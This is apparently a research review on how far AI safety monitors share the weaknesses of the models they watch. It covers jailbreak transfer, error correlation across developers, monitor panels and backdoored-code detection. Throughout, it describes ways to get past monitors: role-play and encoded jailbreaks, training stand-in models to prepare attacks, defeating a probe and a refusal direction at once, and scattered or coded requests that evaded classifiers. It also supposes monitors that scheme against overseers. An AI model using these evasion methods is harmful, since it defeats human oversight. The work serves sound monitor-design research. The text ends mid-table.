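Rewording a request can fool two monitors even when changing their stored numbers fools only one. Suppose a monitor represents a request as (2, 5) and has weights (1, 0), so the score is 2, and any positive score raises an alarm. A second monitor stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (5, 2), and has weights (0, 1), so it also scores the request 2. Subtracting 3 from the first stored number lowers the first monitor's score to −1, so it raises no alarm. The same subtraction doesn't change the second monitor's score, because its first number has a weight of zero. But if the attacker rewords the request so that the first monitor represents it as (−1, 5), the second represents it as (5, −1), and both score it −1 and raise no alarm.

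To find out how much damage an internal attack typically does to the second network, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. They also let the attacker choose the most damaging δ of a given length, which points along w. The share of the damage that carries over is then

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Rotating w at random gives a random direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. R therefore averages zero, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)).

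For H = 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average size of R is 1.2%, and half the time the effect on the second network is the opposite of what the attacker wanted. As H grows, the average size shrinks only in proportion to 1/√H, but the probability of strong transfer falls much faster. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that R is at least 10% in either direction is at most 2·exp(−4,095 × 0.1²/2), or less than three in a billion.

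The paper acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the 1.2% is only an illustration. The result for input attacks is more general because it requires only that the two networks compute the same function.

### Tests on image and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They searched for a single pattern of noise that would make classifiers mistake one kind of object for another. When they added the noise to the pictures, it worked about as well on classifiers they hadn't attacked as on those they had, or slightly less well. When they added noise to an internal layer, it fooled the classifiers they had attacked but rarely any others. Stronger noise didn't help these attacks transfer, and neither did attacking up to seven classifiers at once. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred,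 perhaps because the classifiers' representations hadn't diverged much by that layer.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked eight language models, grouped by the number of dimensions in their representations. Instead of words, they fed each model a series of vectors optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. A user who can only type text can't send such vectors. The attacks often worked on the intended model, though results varied a lot between runs, and they almost never worked on the others. The researchers caution that this variation limits what the test can show.

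By contrast, internal attacks consistently transferred between versions of the same model, often at full strength. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 versions including the original. The cosine similarity of two versions' activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, averaged more than 0.9. It was below 0.05 for independently developed models.

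The last test used 16 vision-language models. The researchers designed text attacks against two at a time and tried them on the other 14. A single attack could succeed on 0% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the target. Attacks tended to succeed more often on models built from the same language model as those they were designed against, while the choice of vision component made little difference.

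This explains why the picture attacks had failed to transfer. In these models, a component called a projector converts the processed picture into vectors that the language model can use. Each model learns its own projector, so the same picture becomes very different vectors in different models, and an attack through a picture behaves more like an internal attack. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the projector and attacked the vectors it produces, the attacks did transfer.

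### When different internals protect a monitor

Representing inputs differently from the model helps a monitor resist input attacks only if the difference changes its verdicts on some inputs an attacker might use. Suppose a company trains a monitor from scratch, and its activations look nothing like the model's. If it still gives the same verdict as an older monitor on every request, it adds no protection against anyone who types a request. Developers therefore have to compare verdicts, including on attacks, and can't rely on comparing activations.

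Judging by the image classifiers, a developer who retrains a monitor with a new random seed will get different internal numbers but probably much the same weaknesses to input attacks.

Different internals help mainly with images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes mismatched internal interfaces as a natural defence against transfer. An external monitor with its own projector would probably resist noise tuned to the model's projector. A probe wouldn't have this defence, because it works on activations that the noise has already changed. A monitor fine-tuned from the model might not have it either, since it would start with the same projector.

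The defence has limits even for pictures. Gupta and colleagues mention other studies in which image attacks did transfer. Some of those attacks changed the picture's meaning instead of adding noise, or were designed for a narrower goal than making a model obey any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate vision component, while most of the largest commercial models process text and images together from the start.

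### Measuring similarity in twenty models

The proof covers two networks that compute exactly the same function, which real models never quite do. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied how the transfer of attacks between models varies with the similarity of their representations. They tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all.

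An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method. A judge model scored each of the target model's ten answers to a prompt from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for one that fully helped with the harmful request. The attack's strength on that model was the mean of the ten scores, and the attack succeeded if the highest score reached 0.5. Several answers were needed because the scores for nearly one prompt in five covered the full range from 0 to 1.

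To measure how similarly two models represent text, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. They took each model's activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of every instruction. Then

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one).

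If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours on average, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

Rotating a representation doesn't change this measure, because it depends only on which texts are close together. Two networks that differ by a rotation, as in the proof, would have a similarity of 1, although internal attacks on one would barely affect the other. "Similar representations" therefore means different things in the two studies. Internal attacks transfer only if the numbers in the representations match, while for typed attacks it matters more whether the models group texts in the same way.

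Real models can have representations that are similar apart from a rotation but have low cosine similarity. Gupta and colleagues also used a measure that ignores rotation, and some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 on it, even though their cosine similarities were close to zero.

Angell and colleagues next tested how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that an attack that succeeded on one model was stronger on the other than an attack that failed, then averaged the results for the two directions. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, but ranged from poor to good for less similar pairs. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14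 billion parameters.

Low similarity is therefore a poor guarantee that attacks won't transfer, as we would expect from the proof. An invertible matrix can stretch a representation as well as rotate it. Stretching changes the nearest neighbours and lowers the similarity, but the two networks still give the same output for every input, so an attack that works on one also works on the other.

A high score on this test doesn't mean that most attacks transfer, because the test measures ranking. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attacks work on the first model, and only the 10 strongest of those work on the second. The test gives a perfect score, but only 2% of the successful attacks transfer. A monitor's conditional miss rate depends on that percentage.

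Similarity may also become harder to avoid. Both teams discuss the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), the idea that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations. If it is correct, a monitor may group texts in much the same way as the model even if developers build the two separately.

### Making two models more alike

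Models from one family often share training data, which could make them similar and give them the same weaknesses. To test whether similarity itself leads to shared weaknesses, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair (the student) to be more like the other (the teacher), using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, they added examples of the student's own refusals, but they used none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

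Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. The largest rise, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. On average, the two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before and 59 after.

Attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, both for the fixed set of 33 attack types and for new attacks built against the student. The improvement was small for the smaller models and much larger for the biggest pair. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a closed model by asking it only harmless questions and training a stand-in on the answers.

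Angell and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer because models share representations. But a student that learns to imitate its teacher's answers also computes a function more like the teacher's, and the proof shows that this alone can make input attacks transfer. The experiment changed the representations and the function together, so we can't tell which mattered. The researchers also found that transfer didn't closely track the rise in similarity, and they tested only three pairs with one training set-up.

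Robustness can also transfer between models. Qwen-2.5 7B at first complied with a role-play attack that its teacher, Llama-3.1 8B, resisted. After training, Qwen refused too, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Angell presented this only as an interesting example. When the researchers left refusals out of the training data, the student's safety training broke down completely.

A company that trains its monitor on text written by the model it will watch could accidentally repeat this experiment. The effect would probably be weaker, because a monitor learns to label text rather than imitate answers, but the study didn't test this. Building the monitor from the same pretrained model as the model it watches carries a similar risk. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in using a pretrained Llama 2 model's representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a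 model fine-tuned from it.

### Role-play attacks and encoded attacks

Angell and colleagues found that attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that encode the request. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit something the models' representations share, while encoded attacks depend on the quirks of a particular model. Angell described attacks that rewrite a request to appeal to a model's helpfulness as probably the most common and most successful kind. Attacks that append optimised nonsense to a request no longer work well on most current models.

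At first sight, this contrast favours a monitor unlike the model. Role-play attacks that fool one system tend to fool similar ones, so a dissimilar monitor would have a better chance of catching them. Encoded attacks would rarely transfer to it.

But an encoded attack may fail on a second chat model because that model can't decode the request. Angell gave an example in which a model misunderstood a garbled request and returned an answer that was useless to the attacker. A study of chat models counts this safe outcome as resistance to the attack. A monitor that can't decode the request, however, will miss the attack unless it blocks text it doesn't understand.

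The better choice of monitor depends on which attacks the model falls for. Suppose one monitor represents inputs much as the model does and another represents them less similarly. Of the attacks that defeat the model, the first monitor misses 40% of the role-play attacks but only 5% of the encoded ones, while the second misses 20% of the role-play attacks and 80% of the encoded ones.

| Share of the model's failures caused by encoded attacks | Conditional miss rate, similar monitor | Conditional miss rate, dissimilar monitor |
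|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 26% |
| 21% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 50% |

The dissimilar monitor does better as long as encoded attacks cause less than about a fifth of the failures. However, attackers who learn which monitor a company uses will choose role-play against the similar one, which gets past it 40% of the time, and encoding against the dissimilar one, which gets past it 80% of the time. Blocking anything that looks encoded would help mainly against scrambled text.

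Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer less well between models when they use types of input that models represent in brittle ways that differ from model to model. A monitor that represents pictures differently from the model it watches is harder to fool with noise that fools the model, but it may also miss what the model sees in an ordinary harmful picture.

### From two chat models to a model and its monitor

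The study of 20 models covered only chat models, which fail by giving a harmful answer, whereas a monitor fails by labelling harmful text as safe. An attack that gets two chat models to answer a harmful request won't necessarily make a monitor label that request as safe.

The difference in task could matter for role-play attacks, which exploit the conflict between a chat model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. A classifier that only labels text has no such conflict, though a false excuse might still mislead it. Its developers can also train it on the kinds of attack that defeat the model. For similar reasons, Angell and colleagues recommend adding external classifiers, though they didn't test any.

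During the talk, a listener pointed out that a Llama model would have almost the same representations before and after its refusal training, but would refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. The objection is stronger for monitors, because their developers train them to do something different from the model.

A monitor that uses the model's representation is more likely to miss an attack if the attack removes signs of harm from that representation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks consistently made prompts appear less harmful in the representations of most models studied. But it found no clear relationship between the size of this reduction and how well a jailbreak worked, so something else must also contribute to a jailbreak's success.

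The Llama models that had learned to answer encoded requests still classified most of them as harmful, which suggests that a monitor that interprets inputs the same way might have flagged them. However, an attacker had retrained these models to answer, so the requests did not have to seem harmless. Such a monitor is therefore likely to do better when training has corrupted the model's decisions than when a jailbreak has disguised the request.

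The algebra from the proof also applies to probes. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse depends on a refusal score, w·φ(x), and a probe on the same representation computes v·φ(x), where v and w have the same length. The most efficient way to lower the refusal score is to shift the representation opposite to w. The probe's score then falls by cos θ times as much, where θ is now the angle between v and w. At 60 degrees, it falls half as much. If the two directions were unrelated, the probe's score in 4,096 dimensions would again change by about 1.2% as much on average.

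Giving the probe a different readout can therefore protect it against a typed attack, but rotating the representation alone can't. In practice, v and w will be related, because both have to respond to harmful requests. The retokenization results are consistent with this, since the adversarial search hurt the probe closest to the model's refusals far more than it hurt the topic probe.

This protection is much weaker against an attacker who also targets the probe. If v and w are perpendicular, the attacker can lower both scores at once by shifting the representation diagonally. Each score falls 71% (1/√2) as far as it would if a shift of the same size targeted it alone, so defeating both takes a shift only about 1.4 times as large, if any wording can produce it. Keeping v secret makes this harder, but an attacker who can see which requests the system blocks may be able to train an imitation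 of the probe and attack that instead.

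## Whether choosing different models gives independent errors

A company that wants its monitor to make different mistakes from its model could use a monitor from another developer. In *Cam's Shortform*, posts on the forum LessWrong, Cam thinks it reasonable to require this of leading AI companies that rely on monitoring to show a model is safe. At a minimum, they could run another developer's open-weight model on their own computers. Cam also points to research in which models from the same family passed information to each other through text that didn't convey it to people, which was harder for models from different families.

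In reply, a writer from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may work against their developers, agreed that this would help if companies could solve the security and logistical problems. But the writer said that for trusted monitors, combining different underlying models "isn't actually that useful". The writer thought more varied training data would help, but that a developer could probably do about as well by training one monitor on all of it. The writer compared this with Kaggle machine-learning competitions, where combining several models brings modest gains and requires a lot of computation, but the strength of the base model usually matters more.

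The exception makes sense because variety serves a different purpose for each kind of monitor. An untrusted monitor is capable enough that it might itself be scheming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's monitor is working against its overseers. A second monitor that the same company trained in the same way would probably do so in the same circumstances, so the chance that both are working against their overseers is still close to 20%. If the second monitor came from a different company and had an independent 20% chance, the chance for both would be 4%. Assuming full independence is optimistic, since AI companies use similar data and methods, but even partial independence would help.

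With trusted monitors, the concern is honest mistakes. Researchers can measure whether models from different developers make different ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. To measure how alike two models are apart from this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define

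similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with n possible answers, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

The first term covers questions both models get right. The second covers questions where both choose the same wrong answer, assuming each picks evenly among the wrong answers. When models give probabilities instead of a single answer, observed agreement is the chance that they would match if each drew an answer from its own probabilities.

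Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and give the same answer to 80. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. If two other models each get only 60 right but also give the same answer to 80, their chance agreement is 0.413 and their similarity is 0.66. The second pair's similarity is higher because less accurate models have to share many more mistakes to agree that often.

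For two monitors that are equally accurate and answer only "block" or "allow", this similarity equals the error correlation r in the formula for joint failures. Observed agreement minus chance agreement is then twice the covariance of their errors, and 1 minus chance agreement is 2a(1 − a), twice the variance of each monitor's errors. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the correlation r.

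Goel and colleagues used the measure to study AI models judging or training other models. In the first experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama did better when the questions were multiple-choice, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

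Using a judge from another company prevents a model from marking its own answers too leniently, but the judge may still approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

The second experiment used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. The larger model can become more accurate than its teacher. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 points, although their teachers were only 4.1 points above that starting level. The larger models gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

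Some of that gain came from things the small model knew and the large one didn't. Goel and colleagues also trained each large model on the correct answers to estimate the best it could do alone. On questions that this version got wrong and the small model got right, the large model trained on the small model's labels was right 42% of the time. This is encouraging for weak trusted monitors because it means a weaker model can be right where a stronger one fails. But the small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the large ones 7 to 9 billion, a much narrower gap than the one between a small monitor and a frontier model.

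The third finding is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to get independent errors by changing developer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and preliminary results suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, might not avoid it. The data came from multiple-choice tests, and the study couldn't establish why the mistakes become more similar.

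### The same wrong answers from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using the published answers of more than 350 models from two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
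| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with accuracy and with whether the models shared a developer. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate.

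On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points to agreement between models and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Choosing models from different companies with different architectures therefore reduced agreement somewhat, but only by a small amount compared with the gap between observed agreement and chance.

Two companies may offer the same model under different names. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

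These percentages don't directly give miss rates for monitors. Two monitors that both wrongly allow a harmful request have given the same answer, so the statistic would always be 100%. It also doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

A simulation of hiring in the same study is closer to monitoring. Each firm used a language model chosen at random to rank applicants for a job, then interviewed the top quarter. An applicant got no interview only if every firm rejected them, just as a harmful request gets through a set of monitors only if none of them flags it. If the rankings of the 20 firms had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰), but about 20% got none. Six firms with independent rankings would have left 18% without an interview, slightly fewer than the 20 firms did.

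The simulation overstates the problem for monitors. Some firms happened to choose the same model, and some of the agreement was correct because some applicants were less suited to the job.

### Votes among models

Similar errors would matter less if a panel of models still beat its best member. Three 2026 studies tested this on questions with known answers, and all three found that panels did so in only a minority of cases unless their members were carefully chosen.

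Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three models on three benchmarks and counted how often a majority vote beat the best of the three. In practice nobody knows for certain which model is best, so Kim also used half of the questions to pick the best model in each group and compared it with the vote on the other half.

| Benchmark | Models | Vote beats the true best member | Vote beats the member picked in advance |
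|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 9.95% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 4.68% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue (questions about documents) | 20 | 0.61% | 3.4% |

Every group of three models could have beaten its best member, because in each group another model correctly answered at least one question that the best one got wrong. But a majority vote needs at least two correct members, and the two weaker models outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

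Developers often choose panel members by a diversity score. Kim showed that one such score, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, mostly measures how weak they are. It equals

2 × (1 − average accuracy) − share that both get wrong,

and across groups of three, its rank correlation with average inaccuracy was between 0.97 and 0.99.

Two models that are each 90% accurate and both wrong on 5% of questions have a diversity score of 0.15. Two models that are each 60% accurate and both wrong on 30% score 0.50, so they look more than three times as diverse. But when one of the weaker models is wrong, the other is also wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the stronger pair. A developer who relied on the score would choose the less accurate pair, whose models are also less able to correct each other.

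Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers and focused on the questions that every model gets wrong. A vote among models can't choose the right answer if none of them gives it, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the share of questions they all get wrong. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine this share.

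For example, suppose harmful requests come in four equally common types, and each of three monitors misses two of those types.

| | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses | Monitor C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | Types 1 and 2 | Types 1 and 3 | Types 1 and 4 | 25% of requests |
| Second panel | Types 1 and 2 | Types 1 and 3 | Types 2 and 3 | None |

In both panels, each monitor misses half of the requests and each pair misses a quarter of them together, so any two monitors make independent errors. But if one alarm is enough to block a request, the first panel lets a quarter of the requests through and the second blocks them all.

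Real models have something like the first panel's shared blind spot. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Chen found a similar excess on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

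When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of the questions. With a list of options, some model in a large pool will often be right by luck. A block-or-allow verdict is the extreme case, since a monitor that guesses at random flags half of all harmful requests. A large panel might therefore have almost no joint misses because some of its members guess, but those guesses would also cause false alarms.

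Chen also found that a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the vote did worse on average than the best member.

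Choosing models from different providers reduced the correlation only a little. In Chen's smaller pool of 15 models, it was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 within families and 0.38 between families on a harder set.

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains why combining models of unequal accuracy works badly. The weaker model can correct the stronger one on questions that only the weaker model gets right, but it can also spoil answers on questions that only the stronger model gets right. The second group is larger by the difference in their accuracy. If the models are 70% and 60% accurate, for example, the weaker model can spoil 10 more answers in every 100 than it can correct.

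Ali tested 45 pairs of open models, giving the weaker model in each pair 40% of the votes. On the largest benchmark, the combined vote was right on 34% of the questions that only the weaker model got right, and wrong on 17% of the questions that only the stronger model got right. At these rates, adding a weaker model improves accuracy only if the share of all questions that it alone gets right is about as large as the accuracy gap between the two models. A model 10 points less accurate than its partner would have to be right on almost 10% of all questions while its partner was wrong.

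On that benchmark, 20 of the 45 pairs gained, by at most 2.7 points. On a second set of science questions, 11 pairs gained, and on a digital forensics investigation task, only 7 did. In the most successful pairs on the largest benchmark, the two models were nearly equal in accuracy and failed on different questions.

The three studies also agree that raw disagreement or correlation is a poor way to choose a panel, but they offer different replacements. Ali divides the correlation by the highest value that the two models' accuracies allow. This adjusted correlation explained 67% of the variation in gains on the largest benchmark, where the raw correlation explained almost none, but only 18% and 8% on the other two. Chen recommends measuring how often all members fail together. Donghwan Kim suggests comparing only models of similar ability and testing the final panel against the best single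 model on fresh questions.

### Twenty-four monitors on sabotaged code

None of these votes involved safety monitors. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open-weight models as monitors of computer code. The models had 0.36 to 32 billion parameters and came from nine lineages, or families of models descended from the same pretrained model. They scored 1,375 Python programs, 172 of which contained a backdoor that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written on purpose. The backdoored programs passed the visible tests but failed on a hidden input. Jha first removed all comments from the programs because many openly mentioned the backdoor.

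Each monitor said whether a program contained a backdoor. Its suspicion score was the log-odds of "yes" against "no", which ranks programs more finely than the answer alone. Jha measured skill by the average share of backdoors a monitor caught as its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 10%, and left out higher rates because nobody would have time to review so many programs. A random ranking scores 0.05 and a perfect one scores 1. The monitors scored between 0.028 and 0.803.

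Larger monitors were not reliably better. OLMo-2-32B, the largest, scored only 0.166. Prompt wording also affected scores, which ranged from 0.069 to 0.228 across six prompts for one 8-billion-parameter model.

Jha measured agreement between two monitors as the correlation between their suspicion scores on the backdoored programs. More skilled monitors agreed more with the others, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between skill and agreement. Weak monitors could have low agreement just because their scores are noisy or bunched together. When Jha repeated the analysis with checks for this, the relationship weakened but remained. Competent monitors from different lineages had an average agreement of 0.58, compared with about 0.18 among the weak monitors of an earlier, smaller pool.

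To find out why, Jha wrote each monitor's standardised score on program i as

score(i) = λ·d(i) + e(i),

where d(i) is how easy the backdoor is to detect, λ is how closely the monitor's scores follow this, and e(i) is the monitor's own error. Jha estimated d(i) from the average score of the other monitors. If d is also standardised and unrelated to the errors, the agreement of two monitors is

λ₁λ₂ + covariance of e₁ and e₂.

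The first term is shared signal and the second is shared error. Two good monitors with λ = 0.7 and unrelated errors have an agreement of 0.49. Two poor monitors with λ = 0.1 and an error covariance of 0.48 have the same agreement, but mostly because they react to the same irrelevant features. If the poor monitors' errors were unrelated, their agreement would be only 0.01, and they would appear ideally diverse even though neither can find many backdoors.

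In Jha's data, more skilled pairs of monitors shared more signal, but their shared error stayed flat. Competent monitors agreed mainly because they found the same real backdoors easy to detect.

Jha averaged the scores of each pair of monitors and measured the gain over the better of the two. This gain had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the pair's shared signal and +0.26 with their shared error. The two correlations nearly cancelled out, so the gain's correlation with total agreement was only 0.05. The same kind of cancellation appeared in seven of eight evaluations, which used different sets of monitors and different models to write the backdoors.

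The positive sign for shared error doesn't mean that shared mistakes help, because both terms also vary with the skill of the pair. Jha declines to infer a cause from either sign. The result does show that choosing the pair with the lowest agreement doesn't select for detection, and choosing by shared error alone was no better.

The separation also depends on having some good monitors in the pool. When Jha estimated d from only the weaker half of the monitors, the relationship between skill and shared signal reversed, because an average of near-random scores is a poor measure of how detectable a backdoor is.

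Jha tested whether choosing a partner from a different lineage helps by pairing each monitor with similarly skilled partners from its own lineage and from others. Detection was slightly worse, by 0.008, with partners from other lineages. When Jha shuffled the lineage labels among the monitors many times, 13% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large, so the result could easily be chance.

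Models from the same lineage agreed with each other slightly more than with other models, by 0.064, but this could also be chance (p = 0.18). With an earlier set of 22 monitors, the gap was 0.104 and statistically significant (p = 0.037), and Jha wrote it up as a real effect. Adding two more monitors, OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, then reduced the gap to the point where it was no longer significant.

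Both new monitors belonged to lineages whose earlier members had scored close to chance. Mistral-Small was fairly good, at 0.407, so it agreed with competent monitors in other lineages. Agreement between lineages rose from 0.142 to 0.168, while agreement within lineages barely changed. The original gap partly reflected which lineages happened to contain good monitors. The same could be true of other findings that models from different companies make independent errors, if the models were not equally good.

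The lineage test rules out a large benefit from changing model family on this task, but not one smaller than about 0.01, roughly the effect of catching one more backdoor in each evaluation. It provides less evidence about strong monitors, because the pool contained very few of them. When Jha looked only at the strongest, too few comparisons remained to support any conclusion.

Jha selected panels using backdoors from one model and tested them on 767 backdoors from six models. The selection rule was skill minus a penalty for agreement, and Jha varied the size of the penalty.

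| Selection | Score on the new test |
|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 0.733 |
| Three monitors, chosen for skill alone | 0.723 |
| Three monitors, moderate penalty for agreement | 0.723 |
| Three monitors, strong penalty | 0.440 |
| Three monitors, chosen only for low agreement | 0.068 |

The best single monitor's lead over the best panels is too small to mean much, but a panel of three costs more to run and performed no better here. A panel chosen purely for disagreement did barely better than a random ranking.

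These results seem to conflict with *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (Koran, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which found that varied monitors built on one base model outperformed single monitors. Much of the conflict arises because Koran and colleagues measured improvement over a baseline monitor, while Jha measured it over the panel's best member. Jha's panel of differently prompted monitors scored 0.226, 52% better than the baseline version's 0.149, but the best single prompt scored 0.228. A developer who has no time to find the best prompt or model may therefore still benefit from a panel.

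Jha's study covers only one task (short programs with a deliberate backdoor) and no monitor larger than 32 billion parameters, though companies deploy stronger ones. Jha tested panels that average their monitors' scores, so the results don't show how a panel would do if one monitor's alarm were enough to flag a program.

### Why a panel's gain is a different question

A monitor can make a model safer even when a panel containing both does no better than its best member. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, two monitors each miss 15%, and all errors are independent. If the three decided by majority vote whether to block each request, 2.8% of harmful requests would get through, which is worse than the model alone. If a monitor could instead block a request by itself, adding just one would cut the share to 0.3%.

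In Ali's terms, voting does damage whenever the monitors overrule a model that was right to refuse. A monitor that can only block does no such damage, because it can't overturn the model's refusal. Its drawback is false alarms on harmless requests. A monitor much less accurate than the model can therefore be well worth having, even though it would make a poor member of a voting panel.

What matters for such a monitor is how often it is right when the model fails, and Ali's adjusted correlation answers this directly. Let q again be the monitor's overall miss rate, r the correlation between its errors and the model's, and r_max the highest correlation that their error rates allow. As long as the monitor misses at least as often as the model fails,

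conditional miss rate = q + (1 − q) × r/r_max.

In the earlier chatbot example, a correlation of only 0.3 led to a conditional miss rate of 73% because the highest possible correlation was 0.43. A correlation of 0.3 was therefore 70% of the way from independence to complete overlap.

None of the studies of panels measured how much a deployed model's errors overlap with its monitor's. The findings on shared mistakes suggest that using a monitor from a different developer will reduce this overlap only modestly, especially if both systems are very capable. These findings don't cover deliberate sabotage, because a backdoor that a model writes on purpose is not an error that its monitor might share. Jha cites a study by Pinto (2026) that changed the family of the monitored model instead of the monitor's and did find an effect, so it is worth testing a monitor on the model it will watch.

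For trusted monitors, the evidence mostly supports the Redwood writer. A developer should first find the most skilled monitor and prompt it well. A second model, whoever made it, is worth adding if it is nearly as good and catches harmful cases the first one misses. Changing what the monitor examines, such as by giving it a separate record to check, may help more than using a model from a different developer.

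The case for Cam's proposal is stronger for untrusted monitors. All the models in these studies were presumably trying to answer correctly, so their correlated mistakes are weak evidence about whether two companies' models would both choose to let an attack through.

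## Whether monitors should see the same evidence as the model

Running a monitor on a different model makes its honest mistakes only slightly more independent. Developers can also change what the monitor sees, but two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite changes. Anthropic improved a chatbot filter by letting it see more of what the model sees. Zanolini found that payment monitors fail together when they read the same forged document and do better when they read different documents.

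### Reading an answer together with its request

Anthropic's older filter used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read only the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this filter. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text for the model to put together, or have the model use innocent words in place of the names of dangerous materials in its answer.

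The coded answers show most clearly why context matters. The request defines the code, so the model has the key, but a classifier that reads only the answer doesn't. Some codes are simple enough to break without the key. For the rest, a more capable classifier may do no better, because the answer alone doesn't contain enough information to decode it.

The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the request and then checks the answer alongside it while the model is still writing. This also helps with scattered requests, which often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble the pieces. The researchers took a classifier built to read requests, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well, without special training for the new task.

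They then paid outside testers to attack each system. A tester had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
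| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
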